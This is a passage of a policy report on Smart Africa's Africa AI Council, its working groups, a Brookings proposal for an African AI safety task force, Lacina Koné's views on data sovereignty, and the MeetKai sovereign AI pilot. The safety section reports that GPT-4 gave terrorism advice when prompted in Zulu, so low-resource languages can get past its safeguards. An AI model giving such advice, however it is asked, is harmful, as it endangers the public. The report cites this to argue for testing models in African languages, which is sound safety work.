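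At its next meeting, in Geneva in July, the Council adopted a two-year roadmap and action plan and set up six specialised committees, according to Algerian Radio's *Zerrouki Participates in Geneva in the Second Meeting* (2026). The Algerian ministry called this "the actual launch of the council's work". It came 17 months after the announcement in Rabat. The ministry also called Geneva the second meeting, although it was at least the third if the video call counts.

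The six committees are the Working Groups that Smart Africa had planned since 2025. The infrastructure group covers data centres, cloud computing and connectivity, and the data group covers the creation, quality and governance of datasets. The talent group covers education and training for work. The markets group deals with start-ups and commercial products, the investment group with venture capital and development finance, and the governance group with regulation, standards and ethics.

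This division took some time to settle. When the Steering Committee endorsed the Council, CIO Africa listed five areas of work, which did not include investment. A few months later, a speaker at the UN's Internet Governance Forum also counted five, according to the transcript in IGF's *AI Readiness in Africa in a Shifting Geopolitical Landscape* (2025). The speaker's list started with computing power, datasets and algorithms, but algorithms did not get their own group.

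The newest addition is the AI Leaders Collective, which is meant to help the Working Groups with specific problems. Smart Africa and the Digital Impact Alliance (DIAL), a non-profit that works on digital policy, announced it in Kigali on 1 December 2026. Africapreneurs' *Smart Africa and DIAL Launch the AI Leaders Collective* (2026) describes a series of short "sprints", each about one question from a group's priorities. Officials, researchers, companies and people who have run similar projects would compare what worked, what failed and why. The two organisations have worked together for six years on a network in which African policymakers exchange advice about data.

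The format is sensible, because working on a narrow question is more likely to produce a usable answer than holding another conference on AI in Africa. But the organisers have not given dates for the first sprints or explained how they will choose participants. The Collective also depends on the Working Groups having clear priorities, which do not appear to be public.

As of early December 2026, the Council does not seem to have published any recommendations. The text of its two-year roadmap does not appear to be public either, so outsiders cannot check whether the work is on schedule. Members may well be advising governments in private. The Council is also due to oversee a pilot of sovereign AI (AI whose data, computers and models a state controls) with the company MeetKai.

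### A proposal on AI safety

In May 2025, before the Council had any members, Wiaterek, Abungu and Okolo argued that it should build up African expertise on the dangers of advanced AI. Their paper, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa*, was published by the Brookings Institution, an American think tank.

Wiaterek and colleagues expect those dangers to hit Africa harder than other regions. Language models work less well in African languages and produce more false statements. Their safety measures are also easier to get around in languages with little training data. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, gave advice on committing terrorism when prompted in Zulu. GPT-4 dates from 2023 and current systems may behave differently, but the example shows why testing in African languages matters. Wiaterek and colleagues also worry about attacks on infrastructure, catastrophes as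 severe as human extinction, and AI-generated disinformation, some of which had already appeared in Burkina Faso.

The plan has two stages. The Council would first convene a temporary working group of African safety experts, which could start immediately. The group would agree on a common African position, advise the Council and represent it abroad. The Council would then call for a permanent regional task force, with staff who understand both the technology and the societies that use it. The task force would check whether AI models in use meet safety standards, study how risks arise in particular countries and help governments set up their own safety units. As those units matured, the task force would become a forum for them to share what they had learned.

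The main argument for a regional body is that it saves money and scarce experts, since few African countries could staff a safety institute alone. Wiaterek and colleagues also expected it to be faster, because building national AI governance can take two years or more. The Council has weakened that second argument by taking another 14 months to adopt a roadmap. A task force would also have no legal power to make a foreign developer fix or withdraw a model. It could still test publicly available models in Swahili, Hausa or Zulu and publish the results without anyone's permission.

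In 2024, Kenya became a founding member of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, a group of government bodies that test AI, so the brief is wrong to describe Africa as excluded from it. Kenya's minister now sits on the Council and could pass on the network's findings.

There is no sign that the Council has taken up the proposal. None of its six Working Groups focuses on safety. The governance group could cover it under standards and ethics, but only as one subject among many, which would fall well short of a permanent team of testers. Wiaterek and colleagues had themselves predicted that the Council would favour innovation and avoid heavy regulation.

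### The Africa Public Interest AI Council

A separate body with a similar name, the Africa Public Interest AI Council, appeared in October 2026. It is also advisory, but it will examine how AI policies affect public participation, cultural representation and democratic processes, according to Whitehead (2026), in *New Continental Council to Scrutinise AI’s Impact on Democracy in Africa*. Kenya's 2027 election will be an early occasion for that work. The Kenyan investigative journalist John-Allan Namu is one of the members.

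Njaaga reports in *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* that the new council also plans to advise governments on local languages and data ownership. These subjects suggest that the council considers three groups left out: citizens who have no part in writing the rules, speakers of languages that AI serves badly, and people whose data others collect and profit from.

Smart Africa's Council covers some of these subjects, since its chair runs a centre for African languages and one Working Group deals with data. But it has no group for elections or public participation, and its members are mostly ministers and executives. The newer body has no more power to bind governments than Smart Africa's Council, and it lacks ministers who could take its advice to their cabinets. But it may find it easier to criticise governments and technology companies in public.

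## What Koné wants from AI, and the sovereign AI pilot

Lacina Koné wants AI that works in African languages, helps people who cannot read, and runs on data that Africans control. He talked mostly about access in 2023 and has talked more about control since 2025. Smart Africa's most direct attempt to act on these ideas is a five-country pilot of sovereign AI, announced with the American company MeetKai in March 2026. As of December 2026, the partners do not appear to have named the countries.

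### Why he expects Africa to gain most

Koné's boldest claim is the title of his 2023 interview in African Business, *AI will benefit Africa more than any other continent*. His main reason was that if software can handle African languages, young developers can build applications for people who have never been to school. He repeated this argument about literacy in African Business' *Data is the new oil* in April 2025. He said AI would give people who cannot read easier access to public services, and that they would not need to speak English, French, Portuguese, Arabic or Spanish.

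At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in June 2025, he also argued that Africa had gained about a billion people since 1980 and that its schools, hospitals and banks had not kept pace. He said AI could teach people in remote villages in their own languages. According to the forum's transcript, he wanted "the most useful" AI for Africa rather than the most powerful, above all in farming, health care and education.

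That November he told Africa News Agency that AI could give remote pupils personal feedback and detect signs of illness before a doctor diagnoses it. He also said that "we" train large language models, the systems behind chatbots, in languages including Berber and Wolof. He did not name a model, and Smart Africa does not appear to have released one.

Koné puts AI's market opportunity in Africa at $2.9 trillion by 2030, roughly the continent's annual output. We Are Tech Africa (2026) quotes a McKinsey estimate of at most $1.2 trillion. Both figures describe what AI might be worth under good conditions, and they differ so much that neither seems very useful for planning.

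In July 2026 Koné agreed to speak at the Pan African AI Summit in Accra on 22 and 23 September and called AI the defining opportunity of Africa's digital decade, the Ghanaian Times reported. Nobody seems to have published an account of the speech.

### The objection that AI is oversold

Chinasa Okolo, one of the researchers who proposed an AI safety task force to the Council, thinks this kind of enthusiasm can mislead governments. Writing for Brookings in August 2025, she warned against "technosolutionism", the belief that technology can solve social problems. At the Kigali summit, she had seen a report that called AI the only way to transform critical sectors in Sub-Saharan Africa. Google co-sponsored the session where it circulated. Okolo points out that companies making such claims want to sell AI to African governments, which are probably their largest customers on the continent.

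She does not criticise Koné by name, and his claims are milder than that report's, but her objection could also apply to his population argument. An app can tell a mother that her child probably has malaria, but she still needs a clinic with medicine.

Basic services that AI needs are also scarce. More than 40% of Africans have no electricity, according to the interviewer in GIZ's *The old Africa does not exist anymore*, an undated conversation with Koné and GIZ's managing director, Anna Sophie Herken. In 2023 Koné said that 43% of Africans were online and that cheaper data and phones could help raise the figure to 75% by 2025. In April 2025 he put the share online at 46%. Networks reached about 85% of the population, so most people who were offline had coverage but lacked an affordable connection.

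Africa is even further behind in compute, the chips and data centres needed to train and run AI models. Herken puts Africa's share of the world's computing power below 1%, and the Rockefeller Foundation gives a similar figure for data centre capacity. The MIT Kuo Sharper Center, which studies entrepreneurship in developing economies, compares 2,000 advanced AI chips in Africa with 38,000 in India's national programme. Meta deployed about 350,000 in 2024.

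Koné quotes several such figures and says that digital and energy projects must advance together. Okolo concedes that the electricity, networks and education AI requires would be valuable even if AI fell short of expectations. That benefit depends on how governments spend the money, since a power line built for a data centre does little for the villages along its route.

His comparison with other continents remains unproven. People with few teachers and doctors could gain a great deal from a working AI service, but they are the least likely to have the electricity, phone and data to use it. South Asia has many people in the same position, and India has far more compute than Africa.

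Simpler systems may reach them sooner. The Center for Global development, an American think tank, suggests text-message chatbots that work on basic phones without an internet connection, but these would not help people who cannot read. Voice systems that work offline would suit Koné's purpose better. AI Hub for Sustainable Development's *India, Italy and Africa unite to bring voice AI* (2026) describes a demonstration of such systems in Kenya that May, for farming and financial services.

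### Who trains the models

Koné argues that if outsiders train AI in Africa's more than 2,000 languages, their cultural bias will affect the people who use it. His concern about language is well founded. The French government says foreign models exclude 88% of local languages in Africa. But he gives no examples of cultural bias, and having African developers would not by itself remove it. A model trained in Lagos or Nairobi could still favour the city's language and customs over those of a rural minority.

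Okolo doubts that anyone can build a large language model for every African language, because there is too little training text and infrastructure. She sees more promise in small models that run on phones. Such models fit Koné's preference for useful AI over powerful AI, and building them would be much cheaper than competing with the largest American and Chinese systems.

### Keeping African data in Africa

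Koné told African Business in April 2025 that "African data must stay in Africa". He expects wealth to depend increasingly on data and called Africa's small share of the world's data centres "a real danger". Two months later, he warned that more than 1,000 African start-ups were using models from OpenAI and the Chinese company DeepSeek on computers outside the continent. He said that once a model has learned from data, nobody can get the information back.

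He is broadly right that developers struggle to remove information from a trained model. But using a model is different from training it, and whether a supplier trains on a customer's data depends on the contract. A start-up can also download one of DeepSeek's open models and run it on a computer in Nairobi, so no data has to leave the building.

Koné's comparison of data with oil is also misleading, because a country can share data and still keep a copy. Keeping data at home brings little benefit without the compute to use it. A strict ban on data exports could also worsen the language gap. Foreign models are weak in many African languages partly because developers have so little material in them. Charging foreign companies for a licence to use the data might serve Koné's aims better.

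Koné's rule is compatible with a single digital market if it requires only that data stay in Africa, as it does when taken literally. A Ghanaian company could then keep its customers' records in Kenya or Morocco, and a few large data centres could serve many countries.

Storing data in each country is much harder to reconcile with a single market. A company operating across Smart Africa might need servers in 42 states, and small states would pay for data centres they could not fill. Koné told GIZ that no African country can achieve digital sovereignty alone, because national markets are too small and infrastructure costs too much. He wants shared cloud services and secure data exchange between national systems.

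Some governments are nevertheless choosing national storage. Biometric Update's *Zambia deepens digital sovereignty push with Huawei AI partnership* describes plans for a data centre that would keep critical data inside Zambia. National storage appeals to governments because storing health records abroad means trusting another country's courts, police and security services. Smart Africa cannot impose common rules that would justify such trust. A workable compromise would be to keep the most sensitive public records at home and let commercial data move between countries with equivalent protection.

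### Europe as a partner

In the GIZ interview, Koné says Africa should work with Europe through joint investment and shared governance, without becoming dependent on a "single patron". Herken argues that both continents rely on a few foreign technology companies, and that Europe has only four of the 50 largest. She offers African partners access to European supercomputers through the EU's AI Factories programme.

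This offer conflicts with a literal reading of "African data must stay in Africa", because training a model on a European supercomputer normally means sending the data there. The voice systems shown in Kenya already rely on European computing. Koné's wording in the GIZ interview is more flexible. He asks for "meaningful control" over data, which could include lending it to a partner under agreed conditions.

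The partnership makes sense for a continent with so little compute, but using European machines would only spread Africa's dependence across more suppliers. GIZ also has a stake in the partnership, since it openly seeks influence over African digital policy.

### Misuse, jobs and advanced AI

Koné says much less about the harm AI could do. At the June 2025 forum, the moderator asked how to make AI strengthen democratic government. Neema Iyer, who runs the Ugandan civil society group Pollicy, described automated disinformation and surveillance that silences critics. Koné agreed with the earlier speakers and said the situation was worse than they thought, but then turned to language, cultural bias and computing power. He takes cybersecurity seriously, and in 2023 called it one of three factors that would shape Africa's digital future, but cybersecurity mainly concerns attacks from outside.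 Iyer's warning also applies to governments, a subject that the head of an alliance of governments may find difficult to raise.

A Ghanaian participant at the same forum asked about young people's fear of losing their jobs to AI. Koné did not answer, but the moderator had given him a different question. In his interviews, however, he presents AI as a source of opportunity and offers no plan for workers it displaces. In the 2023 interview, he looked forward to Western companies outsourcing digital engineering to Africa, as they once outsourced office work to India. AI can now do much of that programming, which makes the question about jobs more urgent.

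Koné says nothing in his interviews about advanced AI, such as systems that could help cause a catastrophe or escape human control. His preference for useful AI may explain why. Powerful systems will affect African countries whether or not Africans build them, which is why Wiaterek and colleagues wanted the Council to develop its own expertise.

### The MeetKai pilot

MeetKai, founded in Los Angeles in 2018, sells AI platforms to governments. Koné presented the pilot in Barcelona with the company's chief executive, James Kaplan. Benamara (2026) reported the announcement on 4 March 2026 in *Smart Africa and MeetKai Launch Five-Country Sovereign AI Pilot at MWC2026*, but We Are Tech Africa dates it to 5 March. The Africa AI Council is to oversee the work.

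Each country is supposed to receive an AI "stack", a set of connected systems including a language model, the software to run it and applications for public services. The main product is MeetKai's MKA1 platform, and the services would cover health, education, farming and public administration. MeetKai specialises in post-training, which means training an existing model further for particular languages or tasks. This costs far less than creating a model from scratch. The company's strategy chief says in *Rethinking AI Deployment* (Deasy, 2026) that the technology can run on national telecoms operators' existing equipment.

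According to MeetKai's website, a government can run the system on its own servers, offline if it wishes, or use a managed cloud service inside the country. MeetKai also sells modular data centres. The partners have not said which arrangement the pilot will use, and the choice determines how much control a government gets.

Benamara says the countries will keep ownership and control of their data and models. The announcement does not specify who will own the computers or who will have rights to the MKA1 software. It also does not give a price or identify a funder. If MeetKai pays for the pilot itself, it could gain an advantage in winning later contracts.

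Brazil chose the company more openly. Its state technology firm, Serpro, held a tender that lasted several months and included technical assessments and formal appeals. MeetKai (2026) announced in June that its Brazilian business had won. Smart Africa does not appear to have held a tender for the pilot.

Developing Telecoms' *Collaboration aims to advance sovereign AI across Africa* (2026) reported in March that the partners would name the five countries "in the coming weeks". In April the Arab Information and Communication Technologies Organization announced its own five-country pilot with MeetKai. The text in AICTO (2026) is almost the same, including the promise to name the countries within weeks. This suggests that MeetKai was making a standard offer to regional bodies, with details to follow once governments signed up.

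The GSMA, the trade association of mobile operators, announced a rival programme in Abuja on 24 July 2026, with participants already in place. The programme, ATLAS Umoja AI, will develop AI in African languages. tech.africa's *Five African governments back African-language AI push* (2026) names the participating governments as Benin, Kenya, Namibia, Nigeria and Togo, alongside four African technology companies. Kenya, Nigeria and Togo have ministers on the Africa AI Council, so three of the governments best placed to join Smart Africa's pilot have publicly backed another project with similar aims.

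As of early December 2026, neither Smart Africa nor MeetKai seems to have reported a working system from the pilot. GSMA's *Pioneering affordable access in Africa* (2026) announced a live demonstration in Barcelona of an open Swahili model made with MeetKai Zambia, but that work belongs to a separate programme.

### Whether a foreign supplier's system can be sovereign

MeetKai's president, Peter John Alexander, defines sovereign AI as a country's full control of its data, models and deployment. A system can meet this definition regardless of who built it. Koné asks for less in his own description of the pilot, where he calls for AI that is "locally governed and inclusive".

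The best argument for accepting a foreign system is that control matters more than origin. Hardly any country makes all its own chips, software and models. If a government holds the model and the encryption keys on its own servers, a foreign company cannot switch off its services or read its files. Serpro applies a similar test in Brazil. Its president calls the firm's own cloud sovereign because all updates are done offline without outside participation. He does not call its services from Amazon, Microsoft and Google sovereign, because they depend on external management. For many African governments, the realistic alternative to a system like MeetKai's is renting a model that runs abroad, which would give them less control.

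Critics answer that a government can possess a system and still depend on its maker. It may need the supplier for repairs, security fixes and the next model, and changing supplier becomes expensive once ministries have built their services on one platform. *Soberania nacional e a política de data centers no Brasil*, an opinion article about Brazil in Congresso em Foco, argues that foreign technology prolongs dependence even when it is labelled a "sovereign cloud". NVIDIA, which sells the chips for such projects, associates "full control" with models built from scratch, though it also accepts adapted open models as sovereign.

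A university in Abu Dhabi uses a stricter standard. SceneNow's *UAE's AI University MBZUAI Launches Fully Sovereign AI Model* (2026) describes a system that outsiders can inspect and reproduce at every stage. This openness lets a government look for hidden faults and hire someone else to fix them. Keeping data in the country is a weaker protection, because under the CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, US authorities can demand data that an American provider controls even when the servers are abroad.

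The critics are right that a label and a local data centre are not enough, but they go too far in ruling out foreign technology altogether. A government mainly needs to be able to keep the system running, change it and hire another company if the supplier leaves. MeetKai (2026) accepts much of this in its preliminary agreement with Albania, which aims for a system the country can operate and expand on its own. In Africa, that would require copies of the models, lasting rights to use and modify the software, and trained local staff. A government could meet those conditions with a system on its own servers, but not with a cloud service that only MeetKai knows how to manage.

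Even then, Koné's objection to models trained by outsiders would apply to a company from Los Angeles. The pilot could meet that objection only if African institutions chose the training material and judged the answers.
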